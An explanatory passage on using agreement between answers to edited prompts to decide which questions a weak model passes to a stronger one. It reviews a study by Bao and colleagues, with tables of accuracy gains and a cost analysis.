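The extra model calls are worthwhile only if the score changes what happens to an answer. The invented model from earlier is right on 80 of 100 questions. Of its 78 stable answers, 72 are right, compared with 8 of its 22 unstable answers.

If the system withholds the 22 unstable answers, 92% of the rest are right, but eight of the withheld answers are right too. If a person checks the 22 and corrects every error, the total rises to 94 right answers. Checking 22 randomly chosen answers would correct only four or five errors. Passing the 22 questions to a stronger model helps only if it gets more than eight of them right.

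A score can also determine how much reasoning a model does. Bao and colleagues tested this with signals already available from the first answer, such as its length and token entropy. With this adaptive method, Qwen3-8B reached 85.6% accuracy using 6,121 tokens per question, compared with 85.8% and 4,143 tokens when it always used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The adaptive method therefore used nearly 50% more tokens with no gain in accuracy.

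### A test of passing questions to a stronger model

In the same November 2026 study, Bao and colleagues used agreement between the answers to edited prompts to decide which questions to pass on. They first compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two weaker models, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4-14B, on questions sorted by difficulty.

| Difficulty | E2H-AMC: weaker models | E2H-AMC: GPT-5.4 | MMLU: weaker models | MMLU: GPT-5.4 |
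|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 33% | 0% | 47% |
| Hard | 23% | 69% | 10% | 87% |
| Easy | 61% | 92% | 52% | 92% |
| Easiest | 100% | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The largest gains are in the second-hardest group. On the hardest questions the stronger model often fails too, and on the easiest it can only replace right answers with wrong ones. Since difficult questions tend to produce unstable answers, the researchers concluded that a system should pass on questions with moderate agreement. Their rule uses two thresholds and passes on a question if

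$$\tau_1\le P\le\tau_2,$$

where $P$ is the pairwise agreement. The table supports the lower threshold less firmly than the upper one, because the hardest group still gains slightly more than the easy group on both sets. Difficulty is also only moderately correlated with instability.

The main test used Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B as the weak models and GPT-5.5 as the strong one, with questions from four sets, E2H-AMC, HARP, MMLU and SQuAD. For each weak model and set, it used 30 questions to choose the thresholds and 70 to test them, or 280 test questions per weak model. The thresholds were meant to pass 10% or 20% of questions to the strong model. At 10%, that is only three of the 30 questions used to choose them.

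The competing methods passed on questions by a single agreement threshold, by solution length, by token entropy or at random.

| Weak model and target | Two-threshold rule | Best competing method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 10% | 81.1% | 80.8% (random) | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, 20% | 82.1% | 81.9% (random) | 0.29 |
| Phi-4-14B, 10% | 71.1% | 70.4% (solution length) | 0.71 |
| Phi-4-14B, 20% | 76.4% | 72.1% (random) | 4.36 |

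Three of the four gains amount to one or two questions out of 280. The other is about 12 questions, and the rule achieved it while passing on only 13.6% of the 280. In three rows, the best competitor was random choice, which a single agreement threshold did not beat. Bao and colleagues describe most of the gains as modest and do not claim that the rule is consistently better.

Sending randomly chosen questions to GPT-5.5 also raises accuracy, by the share of questions sent multiplied by the accuracy gap between the two models. Phi-4 alone scored 67.1%, and sending a random 20% of questions to GPT-5.5 raised this to 72.1%, which implies a gap of about 25 points and an accuracy of about 92% for GPT-5.5. To match the rule's 76.4%, random choice would have to send about 106 questions, while the rule sent 38.

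The rule saved about 68 calls to GPT-5.5. For each question, it ran Phi-4 on the original prompt and six edited versions, which added 1,680 runs in total. Making the edits took no model runs, since they only added a fixed instruction such as "Answer the following item." The rule therefore saves money if a call to GPT-5.5 costs more than about 25 runs of Phi-4. For Qwen3-8B with a 20% target, the gain is equivalent to only about seven GPT-5.5 calls if the rule used its full allowance, so a call would have to cost more than 200 Qwen runs. Solution length needs no extra runs, and for Phi-4 with a 10% target it came within two questions of the rule.
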